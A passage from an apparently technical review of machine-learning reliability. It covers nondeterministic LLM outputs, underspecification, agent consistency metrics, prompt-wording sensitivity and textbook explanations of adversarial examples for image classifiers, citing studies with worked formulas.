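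The effect on a benchmark score can be large when the test is short and the model writes long answers, but is otherwise modest. This matters to researchers who compare two methods on 30 questions with one run each. Yuan and colleagues advise running the model several times at a temperature above zero and reporting the average with error bars.

### Retraining

Training involves chance too. The software starts with random weights and goes through the examples in a random order, so a different seed produces a different model. Models with nearly the same test score may still give different answers to the same input. Two essay-marking models that are each 90% accurate might make exactly the same mistakes, or they might have no mistakes in common and disagree on 20% of the essays.

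D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named the underlying problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution, so the data and the procedure don't determine which one the developer gets. When D'Amour and colleagues changed only the random seed, they got image classifiers with nearly identical test scores that differed in how well they classified distorted images.

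In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Marx, Calmon and Ustun looked at what this means for individuals. Predictive multiplicity exists when models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions. One of their measures is ambiguity:

*ambiguity = cases where at least one competing model contradicts the chosen model ÷ all cases*

A competing model is any model whose accuracy is within a set margin of the chosen model's. Marx and colleagues used a margin of one percentage point on a well-known dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. For 44% of the people, at least one competing model contradicted the chosen one, and a single competing model could contradict it for more than 17%. These are worst-case figures for simple models, because the researchers searched for the competitors that disagreed most. Changing a random seed would usually alter fewer predictions.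 Still, the figures show that a model's good accuracy is little evidence that a similarly accurate model would make the same prediction about a particular person.

This kind of inconsistency is hard to notice from outside because the school district has only one trained model. That model may give a student's essay the same failing mark every time, even though a model trained from another seed would have passed it.

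More recent work has made training repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes two reinforcement learning runs of Qwen3-8B that produced identical curves. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Rounding can even determine whether this kind of training works. One program generates the answers and another recomputes their probabilities for the weight update, and the two usually round differently. Xin and colleagues tested a training recipe known to be unstable on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With ordinary software, the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. When both programs used identical arithmetic, the reward rose to 0.843. Thinking Machines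 Lab saw a similar collapse in another model, but there a standard statistical correction was also enough to prevent it.

Repeatable training helps engineers find bugs and compare methods fairly, but it does not resolve underspecification. Fixing the random seed lets a developer reproduce the same model, yet that model is still one of many that the data would have supported equally well.

### Success over several attempts

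For an agent, researchers often ask how several attempts at one task turn out. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

*chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

*chance that all k attempts succeed = p^k*

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.8, then for k = 5, pass@k is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, and pass^k is 0.8⁵, or 32.8%. Pass@k is the relevant measure for someone who can test five versions of a program and keep one that works. Pass^k is more relevant to a company whose agent answers the same refund question for five customers, because every answer has to be right.

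Rabanser and colleagues use a third measure, outcome consistency:

*outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²*

It is 1 for a task where the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for a task where it succeeds half the time. For p = 0.8 it is 0.6², or 0.36. The next table compares two agents that both succeed on 80% of attempts overall.

| Agent | At least one of 5 | All 5 | Outcome consistency |
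|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 99.97% | 32.8% | 0.36 |
| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, never on the rest | 80% | 80% | 1 |

Putting an agent's overall success rate into the formulas for k attempts is a mistake, as it is with the voting formula. Multiplying the success rates of several agents that work together is a related mistake. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so their failures were not independent.

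Outcome consistency has two quirks. An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score, so the measure means little without accuracy beside it. It also comes out too high when there are few runs. Testers have to estimate p from k runs, and squaring a noisy estimate inflates the result:

*expected score = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p) ÷ k*

With five runs, a task with an 80% success rate will score 0.49 on average, when the true value is 0.36. A task with a 50% success rate will score 0.2 on average, when the true value is 0.

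### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest of which were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

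Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to use the same kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. On GAIA, the amount of compute they used also varied a lot. The newest models did not reliably do better on both benchmarks.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways of approaching a task, so their behavior can vary more. Some of the pattern may come from the consistency measure, since a weak model can score well by failing the same tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar point about hard GAIA tasks, where some models became more consistent as their accuracy dropped. These results are therefore weak evidence that larger models are more erratic, and Graham and colleagues found the opposite on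 multiple-choice questions.

The team then disturbed the agents in three ways:

- They made tools and connections fail with a probability of 20%. Most models coped well, by retrying or finding another route.
- They changed the format of the data and the names in the tool interfaces. Most models handled this well too.
- They reworded each task five times without changing its meaning. Some models lost a good deal of accuracy, mainly on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the task can send an agent on a different search.

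It is odd that broken tools disrupted agents less than paraphrases did, but Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the faults and format changes they tested covered only a small part of what agents encounter in use.

After each task, they also asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Calibration, or how well stated confidence matched actual success, had improved clearly in recent models, most of all in Claude models, but nearly all the models were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. Calibration is also only an average. On GAIA, newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but no better at identifying which tasks they had failed. Users need that second ability to decide which results to check.

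The study reports several limits. It covered only two benchmarks and used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each, and another scaffold might give different results. The choice of measures is partly a matter of judgement, and a language model did the safety scoring.

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, so that the remaining variation would come from the hardware and similar causes. They note that this may overstate reliability for agents that need a higher temperature to perform best. Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, so those ran on the providers' default settings. Their results may therefore include variation from deliberate sampling, which the study can't separate from variation caused by rounding.

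### Making the arithmetic repeatable

The direct fix for batch effects is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Engineers call this batch-invariant computation. When Thinking Machines Lab used it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

Batch-invariant software is slower because it can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In the lab's test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS later built the method into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, with an average slowdown of 34%. LMSYS also added a way to make random sampling repeatable, but recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. Xin and colleagues found that, with larger models spread over four GPUs, SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to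 6.3 times as long per token as normal operation.

Making one answer repeatable can slow down every request on the server. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Because the whole batch had to use the slower method, output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text the fast way, then recomputes it in fixed-size blocks. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests never had a mismatch.

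By November 2026 the slowdown was much smaller. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch fixed, which added 5% to 7% to running time on two Qwen3 models, whereas batch-invariant computation more than doubled it. Detent keeps the fast methods but stops the batch from influencing which of them the server uses. After Xin and colleagues tuned Detent for each workload, it took between 1.04 and 1.17 times as long per token as normal. But when the traffic no longer matched the tuning, one model took more than four times as long as it would have with the right settings.

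Greater precision is another option. Yuan and colleagues found that using 32-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation between set-ups, because near-ties rarely flip when rounding errors are so small. But 32-bit numbers take twice the memory of 16-bit ones, so they propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 for the calculations.

A system can be repeatable without being robust. Detent's outputs match only within one deployment, so moving to a different number of GPUs can change them. A provider may also update the model, or a user may add a comma to the prompt, and either could change the result of another near-tie. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* states more generally that test evidence holds only while the model, prompts, tools and data stay materially the same.

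Repeatability does not make a system more accurate either. If an essay is on a near-tie between pass and fail, fixed arithmetic will give it the same result every time, even though that result depends only on the order of some additions. As with System B, a second run would not show that the mark was doubtful. Exact repetition is useful for an audit or a scientific comparison, but someone looking for doubtful marks would do better to let the answers vary and see which ones change.

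### Averaging, voting and retrying

A developer can reduce variation between seeds by training several models and averaging their outputs, but this doesn't remove errors that the models share. The district could also send the essays on which the models disagree to a teacher. Training several models takes little compute for a small classifier, but few organisations could afford to train a large language model five times, so in practice its users get the result of one seed.

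Voting over several answers from one model uses far fewer resources, but the answers have to be easy to compare. Pass or fail marks are, but five versions of a long report rarely match word for word, so someone has to decide which ones count as the same answer.

Checking and retrying can do better than voting, because one success is enough if the system can recognise it. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time, and a checker accepts every correct result but catches only some of the wrong ones. If c is the share of wrong results it catches, and the agent retries until the checker accepts something, then

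*chance that the accepted result is correct = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))*

A checker that catches 90% of wrong results raises accuracy from 80% to 97.6%, while one that catches half raises it only to 88.9%. On a hard task where the agent succeeds 10% of the time, even the better checker raises accuracy only to 53%, because each retry is another chance for a wrong result to get through. The 99.97% figure for five attempts assumes a checker that never makes a mistake. A thorough set of tests sometimes comes close to that for code, but refund decisions rarely have anything similar.

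Both voting and retrying also assume that a failed attempt does no harm. An agent can draft five versions of a program in a sandbox, a closed environment where nothing it does affects the outside world, and discard four. But if it issues a wrong refund or deletes a database, further attempts don't undo the damage. A developer could have the model propose each action several times and carry out only the most frequent proposal. This protects single steps but not the whole task, since an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only 67% of the time. Actions that can't be undone have to be checked before the agent takes them, and the relevant measure of reliability is how often the agent succeeds on its first attempt.

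## Different answers to inputs that mean the same

Two people rarely ask for the same thing in the same words. One teacher might ask the essay software "Does this essay pass?" and another "Should this essay get a passing mark?", and both would expect the same answer. A system is invariant to a change in its input if the change leaves the answer alone. Write f(x) for the system's answer to input x, and g(x) for the input after the change. Invariance means that

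*f(g(x)) = f(x), for every allowed change g.*

### Who decides which changes are allowed

Engineers can often write rules for which changes to an image keep its label correct. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a shift of three pixels, so a program can make the shifted copy and reuse the label. Some changes do alter the correct label, such as turning a handwritten 6 upside down, but these exceptions are easy to spot.

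Nobody has a rule like this for text, so a person or a model has to judge each rewording. For *PSF-Med*, a test made of yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) had GPT-4 write five or six rewordings of each question. GPT-5-mini kept a rewording only if it would have the same answer as the original for every possible X-ray. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict on 458 of 500 pairs. The filter rejected 93.3% of the rewordings that used negation. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) required approval from two judges from different companies, and 262 of 285 rewordings passed.

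Even a strict filter leaves some pairs whose equivalence is doubtful. Sadanandan and Behzadan treat "Is there X?" and "Can X be identified?" as equivalent, but a radiologist with a blurred image might answer no to the second question and leave the first open. Rewordings of this kind are the easiest to dispute, and they also changed models' answers most often, with flip rates of 25% to 35%, compared with 6% to 8% for swapped synonyms such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax".

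Other studies are less strict about keeping the meaning of the input the same. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested 61 prompts on ten models that handle both images and text, and one prompt tells the model to act as a careless student who makes frequent mistakes. A lower score under that prompt may only show that the model followed the instruction.

Punctuation, layout and the order of worked examples are clearer cases. For example, hardly anyone thinks that replacing a line break with a semicolon should change the answer to a chemistry question.

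### Average accuracy and single answers

There are two common ways to measure sensitivity to wording, and they can give opposite impressions. One is the spread of average accuracy. If A[l] is the system's accuracy on the whole question set under phrasing l, then

*spread = standard deviation of A[l] over the phrasings*

Some papers report the gap between the highest and lowest A[l] instead. The other measure is the flip rate, which looks at single questions:

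*flip rate = questions where at least one rewording changes the answer ÷ all questions*

Like two retrained models, two wordings can give the same accuracy but get different essays wrong, so the spread can be zero even when many marks change. For pass-or-fail marks under two wordings,

*accuracy gap = difference between the share going from right to wrong and the share going from wrong to right*

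*flip rate = sum of those two shares*

The gap cannot exceed the flip rate, so a large gap means that many answers change. But many answers can change even when the gap is small.

The flip rate also rises with the number of rewordings. If a model changes its answer on 7% of rewordings, independently each time, it will change its answer at least once on 25% of questions with four rewordings. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses a stricter score, counting a question as correct only if the model is right under every paraphrase.

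### The early findings

Sclar and colleagues (2024) compared prompt formats that differed only in details such as separators, capital letters and spacing. They found accuracy gaps of up to 76 points between equivalent formats, as Sadrieh recounts in the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (University of Potsdam, 2026). In 2022, Lu and colleagues showed that reordering the worked examples in a prompt could change accuracy by a large amount, and that the best order for one model often didn't suit another.

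In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in the prompt, testing 30 punctuation marks and symbols. Accuracy on MMLU varied by 18 to 29 points in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the choice of character could rank any of the three first. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was no less sensitive to the choice than one with 8 billion. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with an @ sign and 33.0% with a question mark.

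The gap between the best and worst format exaggerates the typical effect, because it depends on two extreme cases. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over the 30 characters, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Someone who picked a character at random would usually have lost far less than 46 points.

### A dispute over grading

A format can lower a score because the model gives worse answers, or because the grading program fails to recognise good ones. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that poor grading explains much of the sensitivity that earlier papers reported.

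Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. A template is the fixed text around a question, including the instructions and the labels on the options. On multiple-choice tests, a common grading method takes the option the model gives the highest probability and ignores the answer it writes. On questions about stories, the usual program counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets half marks if the answer key has "50 years". Hua and colleagues instead had a language model decide whether each response meant the same as the correct answer.

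On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the usual method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When Hua and colleagues graded by meaning, it averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. The low of 25% is what guessing among four options would give, which suggests that the usual method did not measure what the model knew under some templates. Changing the grader made little difference in mathematics, where the usual program could already recognise equivalent expressions.

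This is strong evidence that average accuracy is steadier than people had thought, but much weaker evidence about individual answers, as the paper's human check shows. Three students graded responses to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model answering each question under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions got the same verdict, right or wrong, every time. On GPQA the figure was 52%. It was 86% for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, where the standard deviation was half a point, so about one question in seven was right under some templates and wrong under others. These counts also miss cases where one wrong answer replaced another.

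Hua and colleagues take the human check as further proof that templates hardly matter. That is a fair reading for ranking models, but the template would matter to a student whose essay passed under one and failed under another.

Even with better grading, some average scores still change with the wording of the prompt. Ismithdeen and colleagues checked by hand that their program extracted the right answer more than 99% of the time for two models, yet accuracy still moved by up to 15% for certain prompts and models. Prompts like the careless student one make this result hard to interpret. Results for newer models are mixed. Paraphrasing substantially lowered accuracy for some of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested, whereas *When Protection Overrides Consequences* found no reliable shift in how often four models prioritized one concern over another.

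### Medical images

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on multiple-choice questions about pathology slides, which are tissue samples that doctors examine for diseases such as cancer. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on any system's accuracy, but it changed 8% to 23% of the answers. When the researchers also varied the sentence that introduces the question, up to 25% of answers changed. A hospital that compared only accuracy would find nothing wrong, even though the answer about a particular patient could depend on how the doctor phrased the question.

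*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) warns of more serious errors, including wrong dosages, but its supporting measurements are limited to five older models and 100 questions per condition. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% to 93–95% when the sentence structure changed.

A model can be consistent but wrong. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) uses the term "reliable incorrectness" for a model that gives the same wrong answer however a clinician phrases the question. System B behaves this way. A model can also be consistent because it ignores the evidence. SlideChat, the most stable of the four pathology systems, answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it.

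Sadanandan and Behzadan saw something similar with X-rays. MedGemma-27B had a flip rate of 9.4%, compared with 18.2% for the smaller MedGemma-4B. But the larger model also gave the same answer 85% of the time when a blank grey image replaced the X-ray, compared with 66% for the smaller one. They suggest a trade-off between consistency and reliance on the image. Three models are too few to establish one, and the third, CheXagent, doesn't fit the pattern, because it changed its answers more often than MedGemma-4B and relied less on the image.

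### Proposed causes

Models may group prompts by wording more than by meaning. As a model reads a prompt, each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Aissi and colleagues (2025), cited by Sadrieh, found that hidden states clustered by shared words rather than shared meaning.

Grouping prompts by wording may go along with sensitivity to phrasing, but removing that grouping didn't help in one test. Sadrieh trained two small models to produce similar hidden states for the same question under different phrasings, and dissimilar ones for different questions. The training regrouped the prompts by meaning, but the answers varied across phrasings at least as much as before. Accuracy hardly changed in one model and fell by 4.4 points in the other.

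Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two phrasings, and let p(y | h) be the probability that the model gives to the next token y. If the two states are close, a first-order (straight-line) approximation gives

*log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ gradient · (h₁ − h₀)*

The gradient measures how fast log p changes as the hidden state moves. It follows that

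*size of the difference in log p ≤ length of the gradient × distance between h₀ and h₁*

Language models moved the representations of equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier that Liu and Chu trained brought those of same-class pictures closer together in its middle layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly zero to about 70 across the layers. Although the gradient shrank, the upper bound on the difference between the two prompts' probabilities still rose, so the bound did not require the probabilities to match.

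This account has gaps. A high upper bound allows a large difference but doesn't cause one. The approximation also requires the two states to be close, and a distance of 70 may be too large. The comparison with the image classifier is uneven too, because Liu and Chu rescaled the image vectors to length 1, which means no two can be more than 2 apart. They can't have rescaled the language model's states in the same way, so those distances may have grown partly because the states got longer.

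For their most direct evidence, they ran a model on one phrasing, replaced its hidden state at one layer with the state from the other phrasing, and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log p was 2.49 without the replacement, which is a factor of about 12 in probability. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the layers, and to 0.73 at three-quarters. All 11 models showed the same pattern, though none had more than 4 billion parameters. The experiment confirms that hidden states carry the effect of wording, but this result was almost certain, since copying the state copies much of what the model has computed about the other phrasing. The experiment also doesn't explain why training leaves the two phrasings with different hidden states.

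In MedGemma-4B, Sadanandan and Behzadan found a narrower cause, an internal feature that responds to how a question is framed. Removing its contribution undid 45% of the shift between yes and no on average, but fully reversed only 15% of 158 flipped answers.

### Why a better prompt is not enough

The obvious fix is to find the best phrasing and always use it. Sadrieh's results show why this often disappoints. For each question, take the gap between the scores under its best and worst phrasing, and average these gaps over all questions to get the local gap. The global gap is the difference between the phrasing with the best average score and the one with the worst. Then

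*interaction share = 1 − global gap ÷ local gap*

The share is 0% if the same phrasings are best and worst for every question, and 100% if all phrasings do equally well on average but succeed on different questions. It averaged 54% across 11 test datasets and four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The phrasing that is best overall is therefore still a bad choice for many questions.

Sadrieh scored answers by how well their words matched the answer key, so Hua and colleagues' objection also applies here. It probably matters less than usual because most of the correct answers were short labels.

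### Combining phrasings and correcting probabilities

A user can write several phrasings of the question, say five, check that they mean the same, run the model on each, and take the most common answer. Five answers to a single phrasing would not serve the same purpose, because they would all share whatever effect that phrasing has. The method takes five times as much computation, and like any vote, it lowers accuracy on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

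Another remedy, which Sadrieh traces to Zhao and colleagues (2021), corrects the output probabilities. The developer first sends the prompt with a meaningless input such as "N/A" in place of the essay. A neutral prompt would give "pass" and "fail" equal probability. Suppose this one gives them 0.7 and 0.3. In the simplest version, the developer divides the probabilities for each real essay by these numbers. For an essay with 0.6 for "pass" and 0.4 for "fail",

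*pass: 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 0.86*

*fail: 0.4 ÷ 0.3 = 1.33*

Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 39% and 61%, so the essay now fails.

The correction works for a phrasing that makes the software lenient towards every essay. Such a phrasing makes the software more accurate on essays that deserve to pass and less accurate on the others, so it can leave average accuracy unchanged while adding to the interaction share. But if a phrasing raises one essay's chances and lowers another's for no good reason, a single correction can't fix both. The developer also needs access to the probabilities and a fixed list of possible answers, so the correction can't be used for most long responses.

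### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model on many phrasings of each task. Sadrieh compared several ways of doing this, training on 48 datasets with human-written templates and testing on 11 datasets whose tasks the models had not seen. Shuffling all the phrasings into the training data raised the average score by 1.4 to 4.1 points over training on one phrasing, but it did not reliably make answers to individual questions more consistent across phrasings.

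One reason may be that different phrasings push the model's weights in different directions. For 57% of the weights in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions, and averaging the pushes weakened them by about a fifth. Sadrieh's method discards the weakest pushes, finds the stronger direction for each weight, and averages only the pushes that agree with it. This roughly halved the variance across phrasings in the two small models. The advantage disappeared in the two 8-billion-parameter models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights. Steadier answers also weren't always right. In one example, the model gave the same wrong answer to every phrasing.

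A more direct approach adds a penalty for disagreement to the training objective. If p and q are the model's output probabilities under two phrasings, and m is their average, the penalty is

*JS(p, q) = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m)*

where D is the KL divergence. If one phrasing gives "pass" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5, the penalty is about 0.10. It is zero whenever the two agree, even if both are wrong, so training has to combine it with the ordinary error.

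In Sadrieh's comparison, the penalty worked as intended only on familiar tasks. With it, the two Llama models gave more consistent answers than with any other method on new examples of the training tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. In both Qwen models, answers to single questions varied more with the penalty than with any other method. The penalty still gave the larger Llama model the best results on every measure. Sadrieh tuned the penalty's strength on only one small model, so a better setting might have helped the other models.

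Consistency training seems to carry over better when the task stays the same. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned MedGemma on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The model then answered more consistently on X-rays from outside its training data, though rewording a question still sometimes changed its answer.

A model's consistency may carry over to X-rays from a new source without its accuracy. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested a version of MedGemma-4B fine-tuned in all its layers. On X-rays from Boston, it changed its answer on only 3.3% of rewordings, the lowest rate of any model they tested. On X-rays from Spain, it still changed its answer less often than the original model (10.3% of rewordings compared with 13.1%), but its accuracy was 40%, compared with 59% for the original.

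## Small changes chosen to cause an error

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a system gets it wrong. The paraphrases in the last section came from people who wanted the right answer, but an opponent can search for a change that causes a wrong one. Most research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers, because the size of a change to an image is easy to measure.

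### Budgets and robust accuracy

To a computer, an image x is a long list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A change δ is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to x. A norm, written ‖δ‖, measures how big the change is, and a budget ε sets the biggest change allowed. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, call x + δ an adversarial example for a classifier f if

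*‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)*

and a person would still give the changed image its original label.

What counts as a small change depends on the norm:

- The maximum norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single number.
- The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ0 count is the number of pixels that change at all, however much each one changes.

Colour values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the maximum norm, which lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 steps. For ImageNet it is 4/255. Robust accuracy is then

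*robust accuracy = images the system gets right under every change within the budget ÷ all images*

Under any worst-case standard, testers can report only the worst result they found, so a published robustness figure is an upper limit that a better search can lower.

An undefended classifier usually has a robust accuracy close to zero. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary classifier that got 94.1% of CIFAR-10 test images right. Its accuracy fell to 3.7% under attacks with a budget of 3/255.

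### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a positive score means "cat". An attacker adds 0.01 to each input with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from each input with a negative one. Each change moves the score by only 0.0001, but all of them push it the same way:

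*10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1*

If ordinary images score between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the score by 1 can flip the classification of any of them. Random pixel changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01, so a classifier can handle random noise well and still fail against an attacker.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the change's effect on the score grows with the number of inputs, while its maximum norm stays at 0.01. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a geometric version of this argument. The Euclidean distance from an image to the boundary between the classes is the size of its score divided by the length of the weight vector. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so the score tends to be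 small and the boundary close. Trained weights are related to the images, however, so this shows only that high dimensions make adversarial examples easy to get.

### Searching with gradients

A deep network isn't linear, so the most harmful direction differs from image to image. To find it, an attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient of the error with respect to the pixel values, and adjusts the pixels to increase the error. Training software also uses the gradient of the error, but with respect to the weights, to decide how to adjust them.

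The quickest method takes one step, moving every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α:

*next x = the allowed image closest to (x + α × sign of the gradient)*

After each step, the software moves any value that is outside the budget back inside it. It then computes a new gradient, because the best direction may have changed.

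An attacker who can't see a model's weights can often search for adversarial examples on a different model, since they frequently transfer between separately trained models. Any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for this transfer.

### Competing explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are close enough to linear for the arithmetic above to apply. A single step along the sign of the gradient often changes a deep network's answer, which supports this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity by computing exactly where a network's output stops being linear. An image and its adversarial version lay in different linear regions, and the adversarial direction was less linear than a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The result does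 rule out a network that is exactly linear around each image, but the explanation requires only that many small effects mostly add up, which can happen across several linear pieces.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked to the data instead. A feature, for them, is any function f(x) that measures a pattern in the image, such as how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

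*average of y × f(x) > 0*

and robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. Suppose a faint texture measures 0.1 on cats and −0.1 on dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.3. The texture predicts the class perfectly until someone interferes, and then it predicts the opposite. Ordinary training rewards a model for using such features, because it rewards anything that predicts the label.

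In their main experiment, they took each CIFAR-10 training image, say of a dog, and changed it slightly so that an ordinary model classified it as something else, say a cat. They then labelled it "cat", so the training set looked mislabelled to a person. A new model trained on this set got 63.3% right on normal images with correct labels, when guessing would get 10%. In a harder version, all images of a class got the same wrong label, so the visible features were consistently paired with the wrong class. The new model still got 43.7% right. The tiny changes must therefore have contained real information about the classes. Crawford and colleagues repeated both experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

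This explains transfer well, because two models trained on similar data will learn similar faint features. The claim that people do not use these features may be slightly too strong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed the machine's label for adversarial images more often than chance.

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store features, each of which corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's hidden states. A layer that outputs 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores 100 features, some must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Let a[i] be the strength of feature i and v[i] its direction, with length 1. Reading feature j then gives

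*a[j] + sum over the other features of a[i] × (v[i] · v[j])*

The sum is interference from the other features. It is small on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. For example, if 50 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1 and have a strength of 0.1, they add 0.5 to its reading.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples, reduced superposition. They could test only the effect of adversarial training in a real image classifier, ResNet18, and had to do so indirectly, because nobody has a way to control superposition in real models or measure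 it directly. They suggest that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples, but results from toy networks are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

Stevinson and colleagues claim more modestly that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't necessary. In their toy networks, the changes that PGD found closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features. When the network had enough dimensions to keep all classes separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Transfer between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the training data forced their features into the same arrangement.

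They then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. With two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted the structure of attacks well (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Networks without a narrow layer showed a similar range of correlations, depending on how strongly training pushed them towards simple internal representations. Overlap between classes in the last layer therefore explains little about attacks on a network with enough dimensions to keep the classes separate. Overlap in earlier layers might explain more, but the main experiments did not measure it.

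### Tests that separate the explanations

Crawford and colleagues asked whether an adversarial example exploits something in the data or a quirk of one model. They trained four more copies of the attacked model from different random seeds and ran them on the same adversarial examples. For each example, they measured how far the change moved the copies' average output, as a fraction of the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes. If the average output barely moved, they called the example an adversarial bug.

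The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that moved the copies' output by less than a tenth of that distance. Sharpness-aware training looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the error much.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

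Most adversarial examples made with a very small budget are bugs, but almost none are at 8/255, the budget most papers use. Bugs are also fragile. When examples were deliberately made so that they would not fool the copies, random flips, crops and small rotations returned about 86% of them to the correct class.

Sharpness-aware training removed many of the bugs and raised robust accuracy against changes of size 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, but it made no difference by 5/255. The smallest change that could alter features shared with the copies averaged 0.013 with both standard and sharpness-aware training, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

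These results support Ilyas and colleagues' explanation for larger perturbation budgets, but superposition could also explain them. Copies trained on the same data will probably arrange their features in similar ways, and Stevinson and colleagues found that similar arrangements are enough for attacks to transfer.

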